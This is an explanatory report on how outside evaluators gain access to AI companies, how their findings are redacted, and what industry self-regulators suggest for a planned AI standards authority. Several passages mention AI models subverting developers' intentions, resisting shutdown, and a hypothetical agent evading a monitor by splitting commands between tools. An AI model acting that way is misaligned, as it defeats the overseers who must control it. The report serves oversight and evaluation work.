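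Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators may challenge them in public.

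The September pledges were not contracts, so people can reasonably disagree about what they meant. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, read Altman's pledge broadly. Balesni took it to mean continuing access, and Korbak contrasted employee-level access with "being hired to do a specific job".

| Term | The September pledges | OpenAI's terms for its four assessors | Anthropic's terms for METR |
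|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and documents | Close to what employees see | What OpenAI agrees each assessment needs, without internal messaging | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |
| Staff | Employee-like access would suggest any colleague | Approved staff, and others on request | Anthropic encourages staff to share as they would with colleagues |
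| Time | Continuing, as Balesni reads it | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | Under way since October |
| Questions | Wider than one job, as Korbak reads it | Agreed in advance with each assessor | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices |
| Publication | Key findings, without the company's editorial control | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Findings, after narrow redactions that METR may question in public |

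Altman's pledge is "partly kept" so far on the scale used for a forum's promises. OpenAI has let in four credible assessors, which no law required, but on narrower terms than he promised. Korbak called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to walk back quietly.

OpenAI's announcement linked the assessments to the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. thezvi thinks the assessments plausibly meet the accord's looser commitment. The same four agreements could therefore fully meet one commitment and only partly meet another, so a checker should note which one a company says it has met.

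OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. The claim about standards is largely true. Evaluators have published a first standard for outside evaluations in general, but Anthropic also said in September, according to CNBC, that nobody had settled what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

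The lack of standards is a weaker defence of these particular terms. A promise of employee-like access can be judged against what employees can see, and Anthropic gave METR wider access when there were no more standards than there are now. But Apollo's right to publish at OpenAI is better than SecureBio's at Anthropic, so it would be unfair to compare OpenAI's agreements only with Anthropic's best one.

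OpenAI's second point is a prediction, and a checker can soon test part of it. OpenAI and Transluce plan to hold a second assessment in early 2027. It would last about eight weeks and cover more models, with deeper access to the tests and information on how results affect release decisions. If it has the same limits as the first, OpenAI's critics will have a much stronger case.

### Systems and documents

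Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of OpenAI's assessors can see its internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Staff messages often show what a company knew when it made the decisions recorded in its formal documents, including doubts left out of the final report.

A company has fair reasons to keep outsiders off its messaging system, which also holds product plans, personal matters and legal advice, but it could give assessors limited access. Korbak has described using OpenAI's Slack to communicate with an outside researcher during the August review of the Hugging Face break-in, so some limited access seems to have been workable then. An agreement could open the channels where staff discuss safety tests and incidents, and let assessors request searches of the others.

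A model that lets people switch it off during a test may be safe, or its developer may have trained it to pass that test. In TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies whether models resist shutdown, explains that only access to the training data can show which is true. The article also reports Apollo's view that a truly independent assessment needs an employee's access to all relevant data, logs and documents, even if the developer is trying to hide something unfavourable.

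METR asked for something similar in its October 2026 proposal for alignment assessments. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that evaluators who run their own experiments should ideally have the code and computing systems that an employee studying the same questions would use, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. OpenAI offers its assessors source code, training data and monitoring systems, but only as each agreed assessment requires.

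Reports differ on how Anthropic restricts METR's use of model architecture, the basic design of a model. Reuters reports that architecture is off limits to METR, while UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists it among the things that Anthropic may remove from METR's publications. The difference matters because evaluators must see a design to take it into account, but they don't need to be able to publish it. Reuters is probably right, because The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* also reports that Anthropic told its staff not to share model architectures with METR.

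Reviewers have a safety reason to see information about a model's architecture. Many current models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and researchers read this text for signs of bad intentions. The researchers OpenAI dismissed worried about new architectures that would make models more capable but harder to understand. METR may be able to tell from a finished model's output that it writes down less of its reasoning, but would find it harder to warn about a design that has not been built yet. Anthropic excludes information about architectures because it sees a high risk of leaks. A supervised reading room, as in a compliance review, would reduce that risk.

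### The choice of questions

METR can set its own priorities in its assessment for OpenAI, but the agreement limits it to one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR's October proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company, citing the Hugging Face break-in as an example. OpenAI and METR have a preliminary agreement on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

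A narrow assessment is often more rigorous than a broad one. But OpenAI's staff may well watch the largest run most closely, and if so, a good result there would be weak evidence about the smaller runs.

Apollo's assessment is easier to interpret because Apollo has published the four claims it will test: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These are good claims to test because evidence could disprove any of them. However, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that access covers only specific models and periods. If Apollo finds no attempts at subversion, that finding will apply only to those models and periods. Apollo has also promised to list the questions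 it could not assess, which every review should do.

Goodfire's work is harder to count as scrutiny because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. This makes Goodfire closer to a specialist contractor than to an auditor. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out. Checking whether OpenAI obeyed its safety framework before a release will require a compliance review. METR's agreement with Anthropic is more promising in this respect because it covers the company's practices and incidents as well as its models.

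### Time on site

OpenAI let three reviewers investigate the Hugging Face break-in for the August 2026 report. Two were METR employees, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, whom METR hired as a contractor. OpenAI did not pay them. They initially had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, which brought the total to six days, or at most 18 person-days.

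The reviewers could not read all the material in that time. Their report acknowledged that they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents with much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The reviewers deserve credit for disclosing this, since readers could otherwise have assumed that people had read the evidence.

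Reviewers will probably have to use AI for some of the reading, however long they stay, because automated systems can produce records faster than any team can read them. They could read a random sample of the same material themselves and publish how often the AI's summaries were wrong. An agreement should leave time for this and let reviewers decide which material is too important to delegate to AI.

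Apollo's six people will have much longer, about 500 working days between them over four months if they all work full time, though on a different set of questions. Timing also matters. Companies have usually brought in outsiders shortly before a model's release, after most of the training, when it is late to discover that training encouraged bad behaviour.

Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a separate pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the building. They found weaknesses, and OpenAI told them it had repaired all those that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. An agreement can give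 reviewers a few days to come back and test whatever the company says it has fixed.

### Staff as a source

Reviewers may need help understanding documents and may not know which ones to request. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) described three kinds of non-public evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. Von Arx similarly said of OpenAI's terms that employees help reviewers find their blind spots.

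By her count, only two of OpenAI's four assessors, including Apollo, seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, but Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't yet approved.

That would work well enough for an engineer who can explain a log file, but badly for someone who wants to report that a manager hid a problem, because they would first have to let the company know. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would be much better if companies also let the evaluators choose whom to interview.

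Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information from a conversation with an employee unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. If Apollo can see the system's records for those two days, it can check them and publish the finding. If the records are outside its agreed access, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

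The rule is partly reasonable, because people misremember and one unsupported remark is a poor basis for a public accusation. But it gives OpenAI control over the claims that only OpenAI can confirm. A reader who sees that OpenAI declined an attestation should want to know how many it declined and on what subjects.

Staff interviews became more delicate in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang, after an internal investigation. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that they had violated "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. The three say that OpenAI never explained in writing what information they had allegedly mishandled, and that none of them had shared confidential information outside the company.

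The investigation followed a news report about the design of Astra, then OpenAI's latest model. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source of the leak and asked to see the researchers' messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt denies leaking anything. Balesni had sent Greenblatt a proposal on keeping models' reasoning readable, with the company's secrets removed, and says he had OpenAI's permission to discuss it. Korbak had worked with Greenblatt as OpenAI's technical contact for the August review. During that review, Korbak had argued internally that METR would not get enough access.

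Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI cited their use of disappearing messages as a reason for dismissing them. Korbak says he was also told that he had breached trust by dealing with a third party through unapproved channels. OpenAI confirmed that it had not approved the use of Signal but said this was not the only reason. Wang says the company dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked it to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported this immediately. OpenAI said the access itself was not the problem.

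Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company is entitled to investigate a leak and to decide which apps its staff use for work. Either way, two of the three believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, and their former colleagues know it. Korbak and Balesni both report that people still at OpenAI are afraid to talk to third parties. Their evidence is second-hand and they are in a dispute with the company, but it would be surprising if the dismissals had no such effect.

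Concern about confidentiality agreements predates embedded assessors. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies. They asked for an anonymous way to reach a company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024). OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included board members, both of which were inside the company.

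Korbak now wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with assessors. In a page, a company could list the permitted channels, including at least one that managers cannot access, and the few subjects that staff may not discuss. It would also promise not to discipline anyone for answering an assessor's question in good faith through one of those channels, whatever protection the law gives whistleblowers. The company should send the page to every employee before the assessors arrive, and the assessors should publish it with their findings.

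### Redaction and the last word

Evaluators started with few rights to publish their findings and have since gained more. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. As recently as June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, a requirement METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the report.

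The terms of the summer pilot were only slightly better. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. METR has said that OpenAI redacted some findings, but the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Readers therefore have little idea whether the missing findings matter.

Apollo's terms in November improve on this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. METR's terms at Anthropic seem stronger still. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information. Both companies reportedly sought significant control over publication during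 the negotiations, so a company's first offer may not be final.

The main weakness in Apollo's terms is that OpenAI can redact the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo might publish that OpenAI's monitoring would probably miss a subversive model, with the reasons blacked out. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that such opaque judgements are a poor basis for safety standards. Researchers do not yet have a settled method for measuring the risk that AI systems escape human control, so two good evaluators can disagree about the same material. Readers therefore need as much of the evidence as the company can safely release.

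METR already has a good way to tell readers how much its public reports leave out. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states near the top that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. According to METR (2026), the companies decided which non-public evidence it could disclose but had no editorial control. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR lists the private material it saw, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its risk report, and tries to mark the conclusions that depend on private evidence.

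### A workable publication rule

The opinion article in the Financial Express proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold when publication could cause harm. Combined with METR's practice, this gives a rule that a company and its evaluator could sign before the work begins:

1. The evaluator sends the company a draft. The company has 14 days to correct facts, with evidence, and to request redactions.
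2. Each request must give a reason from a short list, such as security, personal data, trade secrets or legal privilege. Embarrassment is not on the list.
3. The evaluator decides on the wording and the conclusions. If it rejects a redaction, a third party whom both sides named in advance decides within seven days.
4. The evaluator publishes on the agreed date. A passage still in dispute stays out until the third party has ruled, but does not hold up the rest.
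5. The published report states how many redactions there were, the reason for each, and whether any of them affected the conclusions. It also records any serious disagreement that remains.

The periods are only suggestions. A finding that puts people in immediate danger needs a faster route to whoever can fix the problem.

Suppose an evaluator writes in a draft report that Company B's monitoring missed 212 of 1,000 test actions because an agent split its commands between two tools. The evaluator concludes that the monitoring is inadequate. Company B produces a log showing that 14 of the missed actions never ran, so the evaluator corrects the figures to 198 of 986. The company also asks for the whole passage to be removed on security grounds. The third party agrees to withhold how the agent split its commands until Company B has fixed the weakness, but not the figures or the conclusion. Readers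 learn that the monitoring missed about a fifth of the test actions, that the report omits one detail for security reasons, and that the omission doesn't change the conclusion.

Companies will rightly object that the third party is one more outsider who could leak their secrets, and that nobody can undo a wrong decision to publish. To limit the risk of leaks, the third party needs to see only the disputed passages and can read them on the company's premises. For the few details that could help someone build a weapon or break into a system, the rule could require the third party to withhold the passage when in doubt. Publishing a trade secret by mistake would cost the company money but would be much less dangerous to everyone else, so in those cases the third party can weigh the company's loss against the public's need to know.

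A redaction notice can itself create an attention hazard, for example if it mentions biological weapons. The evaluator can then give the total number of security redactions in the report without linking them to a subject or page.

The third party also has to be someone the company cannot reward or punish, which rules out most of its suppliers. It might be a retired judge with a technical adviser, or a government institute that has the necessary security clearance and no part in the review.

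The same rule would suit an audit of an industry safety forum, with one change. The forum should collect its members' redaction requests and send a single reply within the same 14 days. A forum's records contain its members' secrets as well as its own, so each of the Frontier Model Forum's six members might want to see the draft and request redactions. Without a shared deadline, the report would have to wait for the slowest member.

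## Test whether the body's rules can bind its members

A forum that admits an auditor may still have no hold over its members. A self-regulatory organisation claims to have one, and a checker can test much of that claim by reading the rulebook. Six questions cover most of it:

1. Who sits on the board, and who chose them?
2. Which companies have to join, and what does a company lose if it leaves?
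3. Who inspects the members, and who picks the inspector?
4. What does the body publish about each member by name?
5. What can it do to a member that breaks a rule?
6. Who can overrule the body, or act if it does nothing?

Suppose Company A, a member of an AI safety body, skips its hacking tests and releases its model anyway. The body's rules, however strict, bind Company A only if somebody discovers that the tests are missing and somebody then finds the company in breach. The penalty must also outweigh what the company gained by releasing early, and the company must not be able to avoid it by resigning.

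Four bodies in other industries have answered the six questions very differently.

### Responsible Care

A gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984 and damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. By the end of the decade, the main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, required its members to take part in Responsible Care, a programme of principles and management codes covering areas such as pollution prevention and plant safety. Members assessed their own progress and reported it to the association, and at first no outsider had to inspect them.

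King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme made its members cleaner. American law requires manufacturing plants to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals, so the researchers had the same kind of data for members and non-members. For about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996, they compared each plant's toxicity-weighted emissions with what they would expect given its size and line of business. Companies that were dirty for their line of business were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

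The study's main strength is that it does not rely on members' self-assessments. It was not a randomised experiment, and it would miss any benefit that spread to non-members. Still, it is hard to read the result as a success for the programme. King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. A company with a poor record could benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little, and the association had not expelled anyone for ignoring the codes.

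Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later estimated that plants whose owners took part released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. But in a companion study, they found that taking part cut accidents by more than two-thirds. One plausible reason is that an explosion costs the plant's owner a lot anyway, while lawful emissions mostly harm other people. If that is right, a weak AI body might be fairly good at helping its members protect their model weights from theft, which they already want to do, but bad at making them delay a profitable release.

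In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, decided to require outside certification of its members' management systems. King and Lenox's data end too early to show whether this helped. A certificate confirms that a company has a system for managing its pollution, but not that the company pollutes less. Members also hire their own certifiers, as plants in Gujarat hired their own auditors under the old rules.

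### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Industry executives run its board, and it publishes almost nothing about individual plants. It would score badly on any transparency index, yet it is the usual example of successful self-regulation.

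INPO sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other plants to inspect each plant roughly every two years, and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) describes how chief executives learned one another's grades at a closed annual meeting. An executive with a poor grade had to face colleagues who knew that an accident at his plant could close theirs. The utilities' mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. It requires INPO membership too, so a utility that resigned would have to find other cover.

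Peer pressure had little effect in one of the worst cases, the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose management INPO had criticised for years. In March 1987 the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then told the owner's board that its plans for recovery were inadequate, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees takes the episode as evidence that INPO's influence depends partly on a regulator that can step in.

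American reactors became more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor each year by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but how much is unclear. Every American operator joined, so there are no non-members for comparison. The regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators learned from experience.

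INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO's visits nor the regulator's inspections had caught the damage.

Outsiders can do little to check INPO's judgement. The regulator's staff can read INPO's plant evaluations, but the public can't. A consumer group sued the regulator for other safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given the regulator, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the regulator withhold them. Secrecy helps plant staff speak openly, and the Frontier Model Forum makes the same argument about its own channel. The secrecy is easier to accept when a government inspector who can close the plant can read the evaluations.

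### FINRA

FINRA works much more publicly. American law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join, so a firm that dislikes FINRA's rules cannot resign and keep dealing with the public. FINRA's examiners inspect members, and its free BrokerCheck website lets anyone look up a broker's disciplinary history by name. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government regulator, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

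This public record lets outsiders measure misconduct that FINRA has failed to prevent. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used it to show that about 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that about a third of those were repeat offenders. Roughly half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. These figures look bad for FINRA, but they can't show how much misconduct it prevents. The record may also be incomplete, because brokers can ask to have some customer complaints removed.

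The National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's main predecessor, was supposed to police securities dealers, but large dealers had a lot of influence over it. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed from trading data that dealers in many popular shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, which is how dealers made their money. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to do its job and required it to give at least half its board seats to people from outside the industry.

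Researchers spotted the pattern because they had access to the prices, and the SEC could act because it had authority over the association. Without the SEC, the association would have had to reform itself at the expense of its most powerful members.

The SEC's role also gives FINRA's penalties legal force. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC reviewed the decision, because expulsion would effectively put the firm out of business. A private body that uses government powers apparently needs government supervision.

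### The Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) covers a subject closer to the AI industry. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, investors and academics, after criticism of how technology companies had handled censorship and surveillance in China. Members promise to protect their users' privacy and freedom of expression when governments demand data or content removal. The companies share the board with the other three groups, which gives outsiders much more say than they had in the chemical or nuclear bodies.

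Every few years, an independent assessor examines each company's policies and a selection of real cases. The company picks the assessor from a GNI-approved list and pays for the work. The assessor gives the full report to GNI's board in confidence. The board then decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow the principles, with improvement over time, and publishes its decision with a summary.

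In the first three rounds, published in 2014, 2016 and 2020, the board assessed three, five and 11 companies and found all of them compliant. They may all have deserved that finding, but a standard of "good-faith efforts" is hard to fail. Readers who see only a summary cannot tell whether a company passed easily or barely.

Two members left GNI with more specific complaints. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left in October 2013, after leaks about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. US law barred companies from discussing many secret government demands, so the foundation felt it could no longer vouch for their conduct. GNI acknowledged in its first public report that assessors could not see such material. New York University's Center for Business and Human Rights left in 2016 because it was unhappy with the rigour of the assessments and GNI's dependence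 on company money.

A careful assessor could therefore have approved a company's handling of every case it saw without seeing the most important ones. The assessor would not be at fault, but the published verdict should mention this gap prominently. An AI body will have similar gaps if governments classify its members' test results, as they may for biological or cyber abilities.

### What went with better conduct

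| Question | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | FINRA | GNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Chemical executives | Nuclear executives | More public than industry governors | Companies, rights groups, investors, academics |
| Who must join | Members of the trade association | In practice, every operator | Nearly every broker, by law | Nobody |
| Inspector | None required | INPO staff and engineers from other plants | FINRA staff | An approved assessor whom the company picks |
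| Public information on each member | Very little | Almost none | Disciplinary records | A verdict and a summary |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, unused | Peer pressure, dearer insurance | Fines, suspensions, bars | Loss of membership |
| Who stands above | Nobody, for the codes | Nuclear regulator | Securities regulator | Nobody |
| Evidence on conduct | Slower progress on pollution, fewer accidents | Large improvement, no comparison group | Misconduct persists, no comparison group | No good measure |

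INPO has the best record of the four. It inspected members itself, could make a bad result expensive, had members who could not easily leave, and worked under a regulator that could close a plant. Early Responsible Care had none of these features. Its results on pollution were weak, as one would expect from a body that fails most of the steps in Company A's case.

Outsiders need an independent board and public reports to verify that members' conduct has improved. The improvement itself does not seem to require them, because INPO had neither. However, the SEC's trouble with the brokers' association suggests that an industry board can go badly wrong.

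Four cases are too few to establish much more than this. Six yes-or-no features can combine in 64 ways, and the helpful ones occur together in these cases, so nobody can tell whether INPO's inspections would have worked without the regulator. The outcomes are also hard to compare, because pollution, reactor shutdowns and dishonest brokers have no common scale. Only Responsible Care has a proper comparison between members and non-members. These cases are also famous, and a random sample of industry bodies would probably include many that did nothing notable.

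The evidence on sanctions is a little better, because it extends beyond the four trade associations' environmental programmes that Lenox and Nash (2003) compared. They found that the threat of real expulsion seemed to keep a programme from attracting the dirtier companies. The Gujarat experiment also suggests that sanctions work, since plants cut their pollution when a regulator with harsh penalties received honest reports.

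Unlike AI companies, most American nuclear utilities in the 1980s had local monopolies, so an engineer could inspect another company's plant without learning a competitor's secrets. The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar body for the oil industry in 2011, but warned that concerns about proprietary information would make it harder to run. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers test one another's models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Competitors have the necessary skill and a strong reason to find faults, but they would also learn a lot about an unreleased product.

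### The status of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI is still a plan, as far as public evidence shows. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times. The name, the intended launch around the end of the year and most of the details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. By early December, none of the three companies appeared to have published a charter or member list, or announced that the authority had opened.

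Many outlets repeated The Information's report, but it still counts as one source. Stan, for example, wrote that her outlet had not verified it. A claim that the authority has launched needs support from a first-hand document, such as the charter, a company registration or a statement from a named chief executive.

A checker should also not mistake a neighbouring initiative for the launch. On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies attended King Charles's presentation of the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace. One principle is that developers and deployers share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms. But The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported that the principles are not designed to shape a future regulatory system.

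### From the essay to the plan

The idea for the authority came from Demis Hassabis's July essay, which Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* says prompted the three companies' talks. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* first reported that the talks began before Dario Amodei's September call for companies to coordinate on testing.

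Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a body overseen by a public regulator. The body would set the benchmark scores that make a model "frontier-class", update its tests perhaps every quarter, and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security risks. Companies would help design the tests at first, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown.

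The plan then lost its government role. Scripps News cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering an agency like FINRA that would report to the SEC. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report, the White House drafted an executive order, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed the idea and it stalled. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

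| Question | Hassabis's essay, July 2026 | Reported plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Board | "Includes" independent experts and open-source representatives | Undecided |
| Who must join | Nobody at first; later, anyone selling a frontier model in the US must pass its tests | Undecided; Meta and many open-model developers probably outside the first round |
| Inspector | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories | Outside auditors whom the authority certifies; its own testing undecided |
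| Public information on each member | Developers encouraged to publish model cards; nothing on the body's own findings | Not reported |
| Sanctions | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | Not set out |
| Who stands above | Federal government | No public body |

TechCentral and Axios both described a board with an independent majority, but Hassabis's essay calls only for one that includes independent experts. A board of 12 with two outsiders would meet that description. Since writing the essay, Hassabis has stopped running Google's AI work and now chairs Google DeepMind, so even his clearest statements are weak evidence of what the companies will sign.

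The authority's reported functions are more modest than those in the essay. According to 李, besides its work on testing, incident reports and auditors, the authority would spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made. Clearer wording would help anyone scoring those commitments, but it would also give the companies a chance to agree on a weaker reading of them.

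### FINRA without a regulator

FINRA's strength comes from the law that requires brokers to join and from SEC oversight. The planned authority, which people call a FINRA for AI, would have neither, as reported. On the six questions, it would resemble the early Responsible Care or GNI more than FINRA, unless its charter contains unreported provisions.

Suppose an auditor certified by the authority finds that Company A skipped its hacking tests. The authority could refuse Company A a certificate or expel it. Unlike a broker expelled from FINRA, Company A could still sell its products, and it might announce that it had left over a disagreement about method. A membership contract could provide for fines, but Company A would have to agree to it first.

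Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, including agreed measurements, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix problems, and a clear division of responsibilities. The authority could supply the measurements by itself. It could also write the duty to fix problems into its contracts, but a company could escape that duty by refusing to sign or by leaving.

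The lack of a regulator also makes a slowdown legally harder to arrange. American courts have protected some of the securities industry's joint rules from antitrust law because the SEC supervises them. A private body of three competitors that agreed to delay their products could not count on the same protection, even if its motive were good. If the authority's charter gives it the power to coordinate a pause, the companies should name the public body that has approved that power.

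Who does the inspecting depends partly on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the US Commerce Department that already tests some models. Some members of the working group think CAISI lacks the resources for what is coming and want tests beyond its own, 李 reports, but they have not settled how to divide the work. Scripps News called the White House's existing voluntary pre-release review system opaque because officials had not published the process or said which models are eligible. If the authority relied on test results from that system, outsiders could struggle to learn what a pass meant.

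The choice of staff could create conflicts of interest. Those reportedly under discussion included former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and two former White House advisers, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, for the top posts, and Beth Barnes of METR and the researcher Paul Christiano as scientific advisers. Some had not been approached, and others may no longer be in the running. Barnes would bring a lot of expertise, but METR would be an obvious candidate for certification, so she would have to stay out of any decision about METR or its competitors.

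### The case for a private authority

The best argument for the authority is speed. INPO began work within a year of Three Mile Island, while California does not have to open its register of AI auditors until 2029. Congress shows little sign of moving faster. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to know the details than the people building the technology, and that the companies should meet at once to work out standards with the government. If the authority opens early in 2027 and publishes a decent test for hacking ability that spring, outsiders will have a common measure years before any law is likely to provide one.

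However, INPO's quick start is a weaker precedent than it seems, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already existed and had the power to close plants. INPO still had to build inspections and trust.

Testing frontier models takes a great deal of computing power and people who could earn more at the companies they test, which is why Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry. That doesn't mean industry should control the body. FINRA is funded by the industry it regulates, but the SEC has the final say on its rules.

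Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that AI companies need independent standard-setting and auditing, not a regulator under the White House's control. The worry is reasonable, since a president could use such a regulator to favour one company or punish another. In July TechCentral reported critics' fears that even Hassabis's version would leave Washington in control. But a body that is independent of the White House can still depend on Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. An authority would need protection from both the government and the companies, for instance through fixed terms for its directors and funding that neither side can cut.

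Sam Altman said at a conference in September that it was good for the industry to want to come together "and make sure we have enough time to do this safely", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. A company that tests carefully may lose sales to competitors that do not, and common rules would reduce that disadvantage. This only works if the rules cover the main competitors. Meta and many open-model developers would probably not be among the first members, and no one has explained how an American body would get Chinese developers to take part.

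### The case against

A body is at obvious risk of capture when three companies choose the founders, pay the bills and supply much of the knowledge. Capture would probably look more like a series of sensible-sounding compromises than like corruption, with each compromise making the tests a little easier for the founders' next models. Outsiders could compare successive versions of a standard and check whether any founder's model has ever failed. If every member passes every time, as the companies did in GNI's first three rounds, the body has not yet shown that a member can fail.

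Smaller companies have the opposite fear, that the rules will be too hard for anyone but the founders to meet. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over "who writes them", who takes part and whose interests they protect. Gomez has an interest in the complaint because he competes with these companies, but it is a fair one to make about a body that plans to decide which models count as frontier and who may audit them.

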